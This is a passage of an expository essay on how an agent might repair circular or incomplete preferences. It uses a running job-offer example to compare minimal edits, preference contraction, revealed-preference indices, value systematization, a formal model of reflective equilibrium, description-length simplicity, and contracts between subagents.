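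The agent may even care about J3 ≻ J2 more than about J2 ≻ J1 and J4 ≻ J3 combined. It can allow for this by weighting each judgment and looking for the set of judgments to reverse that has the smallest total weight, which is the form of the problem that Song and colleagues study. It would then reverse J2 ≻ J1 and J4 ≻ J3 and get J1 ≻ J3 ≻ J2 ≻ J4. This takes two edits instead of one but gives up less of what the agent cares about.

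Without weights, several repairs can tie. Suppose the agent adds a fifth job that pays $50,000 and leaves five free evenings a week. It now needs two edits, and there are five ways to make them. Three of the resulting rankings are:

- J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J3 ≻ J5
- J1 ≻ J3 ≻ J2 ≻ J5 ≻ J4
- J3 ≻ J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J5 ≻ J4

Each repair keeps eight of the agent's ten judgments but ranks a different job first, so the agent cannot decide which job to take just by changing as little as possible.

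### Withdrawing or reversing

The agent with four jobs might prefer to withdraw J3 ≻ J2 without reversing it, since it has no positive reason to rank J2 above J3. But if it insists on transitivity, J2 ≻ J1 and J1 ≻ J3 fill the gap with J2 ≻ J3, so withdrawing the judgment has the same effect as reversing it. Transitivity fills all nine gaps in the twenty-job case in the same way.

Mindolin and Chomicki (2009), in *Contracting preference relations for database applications*, describe a car buyer with the same difficulty. Mary prefers newer cars and, among cars of the same year, cheaper ones. She then decides that a 2007 car at $12,000 is no better than one at $15,000. If she withdraws only that preference, she still prefers the $12,000 car to one at $14,000, and the $14,000 car to the one at $15,000, so transitivity restores the preference she withdrew. One way to make the change last is to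 stop preferring the $12,000 car to any 2007 car that costs up to $15,000.

The agent has to break every chain that leads from J2 down to J3. One of these runs through J1, another through J4, and a third through both. Mindolin and Chomicki work out the minimal ways to drop the preference for the top item over the bottom one, given any four ranked items. For the jobs, these are as follows.

| Withdrawn in addition to J3 ≻ J2 | What the agent still holds |
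|---|---|
| J2 ≻ J1 and J2 ≻ J4 | J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J3, with J2 unranked |
| J1 ≻ J3 and J4 ≻ J3 | J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4, with J3 unranked |
| J2 ≻ J1 and J4 ≻ J3 | J1 ≻ J3, J1 ≻ J4, J2 ≻ J4 |
| J2 ≻ J4, J1 ≻ J3 and J1 ≻ J4 | J2 ≻ J1, J4 ≻ J3 |

Each of these repairs is minimal because the agent could not restore any one of the additional judgments without losing the gap. The smallest of them gives up three judgments in total, whereas a reversal gives up one. An agent that withdraws J2 ≻ J1 and J4 ≻ J3 treats all three close calls alike, so in this example it can treat similar cases consistently without giving up more judgments than transitivity already requires.

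An agent that did not want to choose among the four repairs could withdraw every judgment that any of them removes. Mindolin and Chomicki call this *meet contraction*. Here it would leave the agent with no preferences among the jobs, because each of its judgments appears somewhere in the table. Mindolin and Chomicki also let the user protect some preferences in advance. If the agent protects J1 ≻ J4, the comparison with the largest difference in pay, only that preference remains.

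The agent can avoid these further losses by giving up transitivity. Petersen's results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* require only strong acyclicity, so the agent can keep five judgments and the gap if it also follows a suitable rule for choosing over time.

### Edits and money

The number of edits measures how much an agent has to change, not how much it stands to lose. Economists measure both in data on what people buy. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another would have cost less, they infer that she prefers the one she bought. They then test whether the inferred preferences are strongly acyclic, a condition they call the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

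*Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives an example in which a shopper buys basket 1 on the first occasion, basket 2 on the second and basket 3 on the third. The table shows what each basket would have cost at the prices she faced each time.

| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices at purchase 1 | 11 | 8 | 15 |
| Prices at purchase 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
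| Prices at purchase 3 | 12 | 13 | 15 |

At purchase 1 the shopper spent 11 on basket 1 when basket 2 cost 8, so she was apparently willing to pay at least 3 to swap basket 2 for basket 1. At purchase 2 she was willing to pay at least 2 for the opposite swap. A broker who sold her both swaps would make 5, or 25 per cent of the 20 she spent on the two baskets. This percentage is the circle's *money pump index*, a measure that Echenique and colleagues introduced in 2011. Baskets 2 and 3 form another circle, from which a broker would make 3 out of the 24 she spent, or 12.5 per cent. A third circle runs through all the baskets and would earn the broker 7 out of 35, or 20 per cent.

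Purchase 2 belongs to all three circles. Without it, the data show only that the shopper bought basket 3 when basket 1 was cheaper and that she could not have afforded basket 3 with what she spent on basket 1, which do not conflict. The *Houtman–Maks index* is the largest share of the observations that are consistent with one another, here two thirds. It would still be two thirds if the price differences behind the circles were a few pennies.

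Dropping a whole purchase is a cruder edit than dropping a single preference. The three purchases reveal five preferences, four of which involve basket 2. An agent that dropped single preferences would need to drop only two, for instance those for basket 2 over baskets 1 and 3, revealed at purchase 2. Another measure, the minimal cost index, puts a monetary cost on such edits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) defines it as the lowest cost of the comparisons one has to ignore to make the data consistent. Here the same two preferences cost the least to ignore, since they involve differences of only 2 and 1.

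In real data, too, the number of inconsistencies is an imperfect guide to their cost. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) compares three indices across 267 American households. Two of them measure wasted spending, and they rank the households almost identically, with a correlation of 0.92. The third, the Houtman–Maks index, is based on a count of choices and correlates with them at only 0.4 and 0.6. In the grocery data that Kader analyses, 396 of 494 households had at least one circle, but the average circle in such a household was worth only about 6 per cent of the spending involved.

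A count has the advantage of needing no prices. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) adopts the Houtman–Maks index partly because the cost-based alternatives depend on how one scales a budget down. But an agent that wants to avoid losing money to brokers may benefit more from a repair that removes one expensive cycle than from one that removes several cheap ones.

### Does one inconsistency spread?

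Local repair assumes that the damage is local, but in an example from the researcher Katja Grace, it seems not to be. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. If it starts with four apples, it could sell them for a dollar each and spend the four dollars on two apples at two dollars each. It would lose two apples even though it was indifferent to every trade. The opposite trades could turn two apples into four.

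The agent can get from any combination of apples and dollars to any other by trading at a mix of the two prices. If indifference carries along a chain of trades, the agent is indifferent between all these combinations. The problem also spreads to other goods. If the agent values a loaf of bread at two dollars, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. Grace worries that such an agent would have no more reason to become more coherent than to become less coherent, because it would consider every outcome equally good.

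De Cooman and Miranda (2008), in *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry*, show which assumptions produce this result. In their theory, a rational agent that accepts each of two gambles also accepts them together, accepts any multiple of a gamble it accepts, and accepts any gamble that cannot lose. An agent that agrees to buy an apple for two dollars and sell it for one accepts a certain loss of a dollar, so it must also accept a certain loss of a thousand dollars. If a gamble can lose at most a thousand dollars, then the same gamble with a thousand dollars added cannot lose, so the agent accepts it. Combining this with the certain loss of a thousand gives back the original gamble, so the agent must accept that too. The same reasoning works for any sum, so the agent must accept every gamble.

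Without those assumptions, the inconsistency can stay small. Someone who would pay two dollars for an apple might not pay two thousand dollars for a thousand apples. If the agent makes each of the two trades just once, it loses only a dollar.

The inconsistency also spreads only to options that chains of preference connect in both directions. Suppose the agent ranks a job with low pay and no free evenings below all four of its offers. If it draws every conclusion that transitivity allows from its original circle, it will count J1, J2, J3 and J4 as at least as good as one another. But no chain of preferences ranks the bad job at least as high as any of them, so that job stays at the bottom. Money can spread the inconsistency widely in Grace's example because people trade it for almost everything, in both directions.

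The agent can also make its repair before it draws any conclusions. It presumably prefers two dollars to one, so its judgments form a circle: one dollar is as good as an apple, an apple is as good as two dollars, and two dollars are better than one. To break the circle, the agent can refuse to sell for one dollar, and so value the apple at two, or refuse to buy for two dollars, and so value it at one. If it does both, it buys at one dollar, sells at two and has no settled view about prices in between. De Cooman and Miranda allow for this by treating an agent's highest buying price and lowest selling price separately. The agent then keeps one dollar as its buying price and two dollars as its selling price, and doesn't have to change any other preference.

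### A circle left in place

Some agents may not want to edit even one of their preferences. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this point in an essay on why people who doubt that there are objective moral truths should still do ethics. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, he argues, dropping any one of these preferences means giving up something it really cared about, and it may care about each of these things more than about the dollar it would otherwise lose to a money pump. He imagines an agent that roughly estimates its likely losses, finds them small and decides to deal with money pumps as they come up, by making a plan and sticking to it.

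Carlsmith doubts that the trouble would stay confined to money pumps. His example is an agent that prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples, and has to choose between two lotteries:

- Lottery I gives apples or pears, with equal chances.
- Lottery II gives oranges or grapes, with equal chances.

If the agent compares apples with oranges and pears with grapes, lottery I is better in both cases. If it compares apples with grapes and pears with oranges, lottery II is better in both cases. The agent therefore seems committed to choosing each lottery over the other. The same problem arises with the jobs. Because the agent's preferences are circular (J4 ≻ J3 ≻ J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4), an even chance of J4 or J2 is both better and worse than an even chance of J3 or J1.

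In Carlsmith's first statement of the principle behind this, one lottery is better than another if, for every outcome of the other, it gives something better with at least the same probability. He later added a note that this was not the right formulation. By that wording, an even chance of winning $11 or losing $1,000 is better than an even chance of winning $1 or $10, because the half chance of $11 is better than either the half chance of $1 or the half chance of $10. This counts the same half chance twice. A sound version pairs off the outcomes so that each part of the probability counts once. The fruit lotteries meet that stricter condition in both directions, so the example still works.

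The agent can still escape the contradiction by denying that only the odds matter, as theories of regret allow. In these theories, as *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (2024) sets them out, an agent compares what it gets in each event with what the other choice would have given it in the same event. Suppose that one coin decides both lotteries. The agent can choose lottery I when apples and oranges both come with heads, and lottery II when apples and grapes both come with heads, without contradicting itself, because these are now different choices.

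But the circle then reappears among the lotteries. Suppose that a die decides which job the agent gets.

| Roll | Lottery X | Lottery Y | Lottery Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | J2 | J1 | J3 |
| 3 or 4 | J1 | J3 | J2 |
| 5 or 6 | J3 | J2 | J1 |

Whatever the roll, the agent prefers X's job to Y's, Z's to X's, and Y's to Z's. It would pay to swap Y for X, then X for Z, and then Z for Y, although all three lotteries offer the same three jobs with the same chances. Similar lotteries can be built from a circle of any length. The agent would need a patch for these lotteries as well as one for the jobs themselves.

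Choosing among more than two options causes trouble even when no chance is involved. Suppose the agent has settled on choosing J2 when J1, J2 and J3 are all available. If J1 is withdrawn, it takes J3, because J3 ≻ J2. Someone who wants it to take J3 can therefore bring this about by withdrawing J1, which the agent was going to turn down. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which a person who chose chocolate over vanilla pays to switch to vanilla on learning that strawberry is also available.

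He expects many more problems like these for an agent that tries to apply circular preferences throughout its decisions and patches each case only when somebody points it out. He does not estimate how often the cases would arise or how much harm they would do. An agent that seldom faces such lotteries or menus might reasonably tolerate the problems.

The agent will also have to keep patching its judgments unless it changes the habit that produced them. Suppose it reverses J3 ≻ J2, settles on J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J3, and is then offered the fifth job, with $50,000 and five free evenings. By its old habit, it ranks J5 above J4 for the extra evening and below J3 for the lower pay. Since it already ranks J4 above J3, it now has a new circle, J5 ≻ J4 ≻ J3 ≻ J5, and has to give up another judgment. If the list keeps growing on the same pattern, every second new job brings another circle, and by the nineteenth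 job the agent will have made nine repairs.

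## How does an agent compress its preferences into a simple principle?

An agent can change the habit that keeps making its preferences circular, rather than continuing to patch them. For instance, it can come to see its values as special cases of a broader one, as Ngo describes in *Value systematization*. Ngo is mainly concerned with how the values of AI systems might change during training, but most of his examples come from science and human morality.

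### From special cases to a general value

Physicists came to treat Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and mathematicians came to see Euclidean geometry as one geometry among several. The older idea often changes when it is reinterpreted this way. Ngo points out that before Darwin, people had noticed that organisms seemed well fitted to their surroundings, but their idea of this fit was mixed with their religious beliefs. Evolutionary theory explained the fit and also changed what biologists meant by it.

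An agent that systematizes its values balances simplicity against conservatism, much as a scientist balances simplicity against agreement with the data. The agent's existing preferences serve as its data. *Reflections on reflective equilibrium* (Cummins, 1998) describes how scientists dismiss observations that don't fit their theory as noise if they plausibly can, and otherwise amend the theory. What they can plausibly dismiss depends partly on the theory they already hold. Likewise, an agent that has adopted "more pay is better" can dismiss J2 ≻ J1, J3 ≻ J2 and J4 ≻ J3 as lapses. The parallel is imperfect because a scientist who suspects noise can repeat the measurement, whereas the agent may compare J2 with J1 again and still want the extra evening.

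Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare, and they see many of their earlier intuitions as special cases of that goal. Utilitarianism gives clear answers where ordinary intuitions give none, but it also requires accepting many conclusions that most people reject. Ngo therefore thinks it appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

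Other people systematize less drastically. Someone may extend concern for family and neighbours to a much wider circle, or turn many separate worries about damage to nature into a general commitment to the environment. Ngo also cites moral foundations theory, which traces morality to five sources, one of them care about harm. Many Westerners treat the other four as ways to prevent harm, and they condemn harmless violations, such as consensual cannibalism of the dead, much less often than other people do. People feel less urge to systematize outside morality, and few try to derive their taste in food from a principle.

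Systematizing can turn an end into a means. Ngo describes someone who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its consequences, and starts lying whenever it is useful. This person behaves much as before as long as honesty has the best consequences. Similarly, after adopting "more pay is better", the agent with the jobs could still protect its free evenings if rest helps it earn a promotion. But it would give up all of them for one more dollar of pay, which it would never have done under its old habit.

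### Narrower values, and simplicity for whom

Values can also become simpler by becoming narrower, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. He imagines an AI system that has learned to value acquiring resources and is then trained further with money as the only resource available. Valuing money would earn it as much reward as valuing resources in general, so if money is also simpler to value, the broader value may disappear. Similarly, people sometimes start out wanting to do good in general and end up caring mainly about one cause, or start out wanting a successful career and end up with a few specific ambitions.

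The two processes can work together. Suppose an agent has many values and systematizes all but one. That one value now accounts for much of the remaining complexity, so dropping it would simplify the agent's values considerably. For example, an agent that has merged salary, pension and bonuses into lifetime income might then drop its concern for free evenings, even though it would have kept that concern when it had many others.

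Whether a value is simple depends on the concepts the agent already uses to understand the world. Ngo says it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. In a reply to a reader, he gives the example of an agent that wants one particular gear to keep turning. If the gear repairs itself by replacing its atoms, it becomes hard to define what counts as the same gear. "The gear that moves the piston" may be much easier to define, so an agent that understands the machine may come to value that instead.

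A simple value can also be complicated to act on. A utilitarian who worked out every decision from first principles would need an elaborate model of the consequences. Ngo notes that utilitarians usually avoid this by adopting intermediate goals and following them in most cases. He still thinks the problem requires a better notion of simplicity, one that covers both an agent's values and its model of the world.

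### Scoring principles against judgments

Philosophers make a similar trade-off when they use the method John Rawls named *reflective equilibrium*. They start from judgments they made in circumstances suited to moral deliberation and look for general principles that might fit them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reflective Equilibrium*). They then adjust the judgments and principles to each other until the two agree. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turn this method into a model a computer can run in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

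The model starts with a fixed list of N sentences, each of which the agent can accept, deny or leave open. The agent's *commitments* are the sentences it accepts or denies. Its *theory* is a consistent set of sentences, its principles, together with everything that follows from them. Beisbart and colleagues score each combination of commitments and theory in three ways:

- *Account* measures how well the theory fits the commitments. It equals 1 − (d/N)², where each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to entail adds 1 to d, and each consequence of the theory that the agent has not accepted adds 0.3.
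- *Systematicity* measures how much the theory gets out of few principles. It equals 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences that the theory settles.
- *Faithfulness* measures how much of the starting point survives. It equals 1 − (l/N)², where l is the number of starting commitments that the agent no longer holds. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted average of the three. To improve it, the agent chooses the theory that scores best given its current commitments, then the commitments that score best given that theory. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

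One of their examples has seven sentences, s1 to s7. The first, s1, entails s3, s4 and s5 and rules out s6, while s2 entails s5, s6 and s7 and rules out s4. The agent starts out accepting s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness, it goes through these changes:

1. It adopts a theory with two principles, s2 and s3.
2. It changes its commitments to match, which means denying s4.
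3. It drops s3 from the theory, because the gain in systematicity now outweighs the loss of fit.
4. It stops accepting s3, which the theory no longer supports.

The agent's five starting commitments were consistent, so it had nothing to repair. It gave up two of them only because no single principle could cover all five. It might equally have ended up with s1 as its principle, since the starting point favours neither s1 nor the principle it adopted.

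### When the weights favour a patch

For the jobs, the list contains the six pairwise comparisons and two general rules, "more pay is better" and "more evenings are better". We assume that rankings must be transitive and have no ties. We also leave out the squares to simplify the arithmetic, so each shortfall counts in proportion to its size. The possible outcomes then score as follows.

| Outcome | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness |
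|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all six judgments, with "more pay" as the theory | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse J3 ≻ J2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Withdraw the three one-step judgments | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Adopt "more pay is better" | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

Reversing J3 ≻ J2 gives up one starting commitment out of a possible eight, so faithfulness is 0.875. The resulting ranking, J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J3, requires three principles, such as J2 ≻ J1, J1 ≻ J4 and J4 ≻ J3. Together they rank every pair of jobs and contradict both general rules, which settles all eight sentences and makes systematicity 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The single principle "More pay is better" also settles all eight, but adopting it gives up three starting commitments.

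The patch is therefore ahead by 0.25 on faithfulness and behind by 0.25 on systematicity, so the winner depends on which of the two has more weight. With weights of 0.5 for account, 0.3 for faithfulness and 0.2 for systematicity, the patch wins with about 0.91 to the rule's 0.89. If faithfulness and systematicity swap weights, the rule wins with about 0.93 to the patch's 0.90.

If faithfulness outweighs account, the agent repairs nothing. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* tests the original model and three variants, two of which count shortfalls in proportion to their size. According to its *Summary*, the best outcomes in those two variants always keep every starting commitment when faithfulness has more weight than account. When account has more weight, the commitments always match the theory exactly. An agent that gives faithfulness more weight would accept "more pay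 is better", or perhaps the patched ranking, as its theory and go on choosing in circles.

Withdrawing the three close calls is never the single best option, since "more pay" scores at least as well on every measure. That happens because the model penalizes withdrawing a commitment as much as reversing it, and scores a theory with few consequences lower on systematicity. Someone who thinks it is better to admit a gap than to invent a preference will want to score withdrawal differently.

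"More evenings are better" also keeps three of the six judgments and has the same scores as "more pay is better". So with four jobs, an agent in the model that wants a simple principle has no reason to prefer either rule. With twenty jobs, it has reason to prefer the pay rule, which overturns 19 of the 190 judgments, while the evenings rule overturns 171.

The longer list also makes compression easier to justify. The agent needs nineteen principles to write down the patched ranking, which keeps only ten more judgments than "more pay" does. The rule beats the patch when systematicity has more than five ninths of the weight of faithfulness, but with four jobs, systematicity needed more weight than faithfulness.

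### Why an agent may stop at the patch

Even an agent whose weights favour the rule may never adopt it. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for account, 0.3 for systematicity and 0.2 for faithfulness, so that "more pay" beats the patch for the four jobs. The agent first looks for the theory that best suits its six current judgments. The patched ranking fits five and "more pay" only three, so the agent chooses the patched ranking. It then reverses J3 ≻ J2 to match. Its theory and commitments now agree perfectly, and switching to "more pay" would upset that agreement. To reach the better outcome, the agent would have to change its theory and several judgments at once, but it changes only its theory or its judgments at each step.

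For these four jobs, the stepwise process reaches a simple rule only if systematicity has more weight than account. Beisbart and colleagues know that the process can stop short of the best outcome. In their own example, it reached the best outcome 95 per cent of the time from 500 random sets of starting commitments, and 88 per cent of the time with 500 random choices of weights. The four jobs are among the exceptions because the patch fits the starting judgments so well.

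Because of the squares in the original formulas, the first misfit between theory and commitments lowers the score very little, and each later one lowers it more. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues use, one of the highest-scoring outcomes is to adopt "more pay is better" but keep a single close call, such as J2 ≻ J1, that contradicts it. Beisbart and colleagues would not call this a reflective equilibrium, since they require the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other. But it is a recognisable state of mind, in which someone holds a rule and one stubborn exception. The agent's comparisons even form a proper ranking, J2 ≻ J1 ≻ J3 ≻ J4. In the stepwise process, the same weights lead to the patch.

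Nothing in the model independently justifies any particular weights. Beisbart and colleagues consider fixing them so that the results match what defenders of the method expect, letting them vary with the topic, or leaving them to each agent. They add that the critics' claim that reflective equilibrium is too conservative and the defenders' claim that it removes inconsistencies both depend on the weights.

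In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel tests this charge by comparing the model of reflective equilibrium with two more cautious procedures. One keeps the starting commitments if they are consistent and otherwise gives up one at random. The other finds the smallest set of principles behind the starting commitments and fits the commitments to it. Across 11,250 simulated set-ups and two settings of the weights, the model did better than these procedures only with particular weights, and the ones that worked well put most of the weight on account and systematicity. Freivogel wants a method that can move away from its starting point because the starting point may contain prejudices. An agent that has no such doubts about its love of free evenings could take the same result as a warning that these weights may lead it to give up that preference.

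As the *Summary* notes, the measure of systematicity gives every theory with a single principle the same score, however little that principle covers. "J1 is better than J4" counts as just as systematic as "more pay is better", although it settles only one comparison of the jobs and the general rule settles six. The account score separates the two in this example, but systematicity alone does not favor the broader principle.

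### Counting bits

Description length is another measure of simplicity, and this one does reward breadth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) states the principle behind it, which is that the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. When the model is a rule with exceptions, the length is the number of bits needed for the rule plus the number needed for the exceptions.

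Four jobs can be ranked in 24 ways, so specifying an arbitrary ranking takes log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Twenty jobs can be ranked in 20! ways, so specifying one takes about 61 bits. The length of the rule "more pay is better" does not depend on the number of jobs. If the agent has sixteen concepts by which it could rank them, it needs four bits to specify pay and one more to specify that more is better. Those five bits are slightly more than an arbitrary ranking of four jobs needs, but only about a twelfth as many as an arbitrary ranking of twenty needs.

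This illustrates Ngo's point about concepts. An agent with a thousand concepts would need about ten bits to specify the concept of pay. An agent without that concept could not state the rule and might have to write out the ranking.

The original preferences and the smallest repair can both be written as "more pay is better" with exceptions for some of the choices between close options. Each exception makes the description longer. Suppose the agent first states how many exceptions there are and then which pairs they concern.

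| Preferences | Exceptions, four jobs | Bits | Exceptions, twenty jobs | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "More pay is better" | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Smallest repair | 2 | 6.7 | 10 | 61.1 |
| Original preferences | 3 | 7.1 | 19 | 93.3 |

The figures leave out the five bits for the rule itself, which are the same in every row. Here, patching and compression differ only in how many exceptions the agent keeps. With twenty jobs, an agent that goes from the smallest repair to the bare rule saves about 54 bits and gives up ten judgments, or about 5.4 bits per judgment. With four jobs, it saves about 4 bits and gives up two judgments, or only about 2 bits per judgment. The agent decides how many bits a judgment is worth, just as it chose the weights in the model of reflective equilibrium.

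The difference grows with each new job. Adding a twenty-first job to an arbitrary ranking takes another 4.4 bits, because the agent has to choose among 21 places, while the rule "more pay is better" needs no extra bits.

The exceptions follow a pattern that these figures leave out. The agent's old habit is to go by evenings when the pay is close, and a clause stating that habit covers all nineteen exceptions in far fewer than 93 bits. An agent that looked only for the shortest exact description of its judgments would therefore keep its incoherent preferences. Compression removes the circles only if the agent also requires the result to have none.

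The smallest repair also follows a pattern, since the agent can pair off the jobs from the top of the pay scale and compare them by evenings within each pair and by pay otherwise. But whether it prefers J2 to J1 then depends on which other jobs are on the list. If a new job paying $100,000 is added at the top of the list, it pairs with J1, and J2 pairs with J3. The agent then compares J1 and J2 by pay and J2 and J3 by evenings, which reverses two of its preferences. By contrast, "more pay is better" compares any two jobs the same way, whatever else is available.

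### Coherence as predictability

Qiu and colleagues connect description length with a quantity they call coherence. They want to explain why language models can become more accurate without outside feedback, for instance when copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question. In their theory, a model gives one answer to each question in a set. The coherence of these answers is the logarithm of their joint probability under a prior model, which in practice is usually a language model before any further training.

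The coherence of a set of answers is the sum of the logarithms of each answer's probability given the answers before it. Their example has two questions, which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on fries. Thirty per cent of people use mayonnaise on both. The other 70 per cent divide equally among four combinations, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries, at 17.5 per cent each. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, by 35 per cent to 30, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries by the same margin. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely pair of answers, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3, or −1.74, compared with −2.51 for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries.

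A standard result in coding theory is that a good code describes a message of probability P in about −log₂ P bits, so more probable messages get shorter descriptions. Mayonnaise on both therefore takes 1.74 bits, or 2 after rounding up, and mustard with ketchup takes 3. The number of bits is the coherence with its sign reversed, so the most coherent set of answers also has the shortest description.

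In machine learning, *regularisation* means penalising complicated answers so that a model doesn't just memorise its examples. Qiu and colleagues use a penalty that grows with description length, so maximising coherence minimises the penalty. They also prove a limit on the gap between accuracy on the labelled examples and accuracy on all the questions. If a set of answers takes b bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ the gap is at most √[(2b + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / (2N)], where N is the number of labelled examples. With a thousand examples and δ at 0.05, the limit is about 25 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 61 bits, and about 13 points for one that takes 13 bits.

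Qiu and colleagues also prove that the prior which best approximates the source of the true answers gives the highest guaranteed accuracy in the worst case, which is why they use a pretrained language model. They note that a better guarantee does not mean better results in typical cases. Their experiments also show that accuracy can fall if the process runs too long. A small language model initially answered about 25 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly. Runs with the best setting peaked at 46 per cent on average, usually about halfway through the forty rounds, but ended at 36 per cent. The researchers suspect that the process can settle on answers that fit together well but are wrong.

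The guarantee is about accuracy, so it applies only where an answer can be right or wrong. When an agent ranks jobs by what it cares about, there may be no correct ranking to approximate. The equivalence still shows that the agent's preferences have a short description if they are predictable, but it doesn't show whether the agent should want preferences with a shorter description.

Coherence in this sense also doesn't protect an agent from a money pump. Suppose a prior model has learned from a population in which 40 per cent of people choose jobs by the agent's old habit, 35 per cent always take the higher pay and 25 per cent always take more free evenings. The most coherent set of answers to the six comparisons is the circular one, which takes 1.3 bits, compared with 1.5 for always choosing higher pay and 2 for always choosing more evenings. A ranking that nobody in the population holds,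 such as J3 ≻ J1 ≻ J4 ≻ J2, is safe from the broker but has the lowest coherence possible. An agent that maximised coherence with this prior would therefore give the circular answers and keep paying the broker.

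## Do gaps in an agent's preferences push it towards a complete ranking?

An agent that withdraws its three close calls among the jobs is safe from money pumps if it also chooses by a suitable rule. It may still have a reason to fill the resulting gaps if that would get it more of what it already wants, and John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that it would. Wentworth had earlier held that an agent with gaps need not lose anything, and pictured it as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and a veto. He changed his mind when the AI safety researcher Nate Soares pointed out that the members of such a committee can make deals.

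### A deal between two pizza eaters

In the essay's example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David have one pizza at a time and get a few random offers to swap it for another. They accept only if both prefer the new topping. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those. John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni.

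Before the offers begin, John and David can sign a contract. John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David gives up his veto on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair then has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both of them gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose that in 100 runs without a contract, they would end up with mushroom 50 times and anchovy 50 times. In ten of the mushroom runs someone offers them anchovy, and in twenty of the anchovy runs someone offers them pepperoni. If both always waive their vetoes, they get 40 mushroom pizzas, 40 anchovy and 20 pepperoni. John's total utility rises from 150 to 180, but David's stays at 200, so David has no reason to sign. If there were thirty offers of pepperoni instead of twenty, signing would leave him worse off.

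Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise. John always waives his veto, and a coin toss before each run decides whether David waives his.

| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 200 |
| Only John waives | 40 | 60 | 0 | 140 | 220 |
| John always waives, David half the time | 40 | 50 | 10 | 160 | 210 |
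| Both always waive | 40 | 40 | 20 | 180 | 200 |

With the coin toss, they get as many anchovy pizzas as they would without a contract, and ten mushroom pizzas are in effect replaced with pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, regardless of how strong their preferences are.

A suitable probability always exists, as long as both kinds of offer sometimes come. John and David get more anchovy pizzas when John waives his veto more often, and fewer when David does. If the number falls when both always waive, as it does here, David can waive less often until the number is back where it started. If it rises, John can waive less often.

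### Strong incompleteness

A single agent can do the same thing by committing in advance. Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences *strongly incomplete* if it prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. This is a version of the sweetening test, since improving A to B still leaves the agent with no preference between it and C. They claim an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always gain by filling gaps at random, and that any other agent already has a utility function.

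The second half of the claim rests on a short argument. Suppose an agent has no preference between X and Y but prefers Z to X. Unless its preferences are strongly incomplete, it must also rank Z against Y. It can't prefer Y to Z, because it would then prefer Y to X by transitivity, so it prefers Z to Y. By the same reasoning, if it prefers X to Z, it also prefers Y to Z. Options that the agent doesn't rank against each other therefore compare the same way with everything else, and a utility function can give them the same number. In the runs where David keeps his veto, for example, the pair still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, but now ranks both above mushroom and below sausage.

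The argument requires transitivity, and the job preferences are not transitive after the smallest repair. The agent that withdrew only J3 ≻ J2 has a single gap, so its preferences are not strongly incomplete. But no utility function represents them, because J2 and J3 would need the same number, while J1 would need a number lower than J2's and higher than J3's.

The agent that withdrew all three close calls is a better fit. It prefers J1 to J3 and ranks J2 against neither, and it prefers J2 to J4 and ranks J3 against neither. If it accepts only swaps to jobs it prefers, it will refuse to give up J3 for J2, or J2 for J1. Under the contracts, it would accept both swaps, and would also give up J4 for J3. When all the waivers apply, it ranks the jobs by pay alone, which reverses every close call it started with. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, an agent that meant only to withdraw some judgments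 may end up reversing them.

### Short-sighted vetoes

Wentworth and Lorell offer the argument as a sketch and list several weaknesses. John and David consider only whether they like the new topping better, not what they could later trade it for. If many vegetarians were trading sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, both would want a mushroom pizza to trade. The argument could use the value of having each pizza, given the offers still to come, but that value changes as time runs out and the two learn more. They would then need to agree on a policy instead of a fixed ranking. If they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probability that suits both, although they might be able to bet with each other or trade insurance instead.

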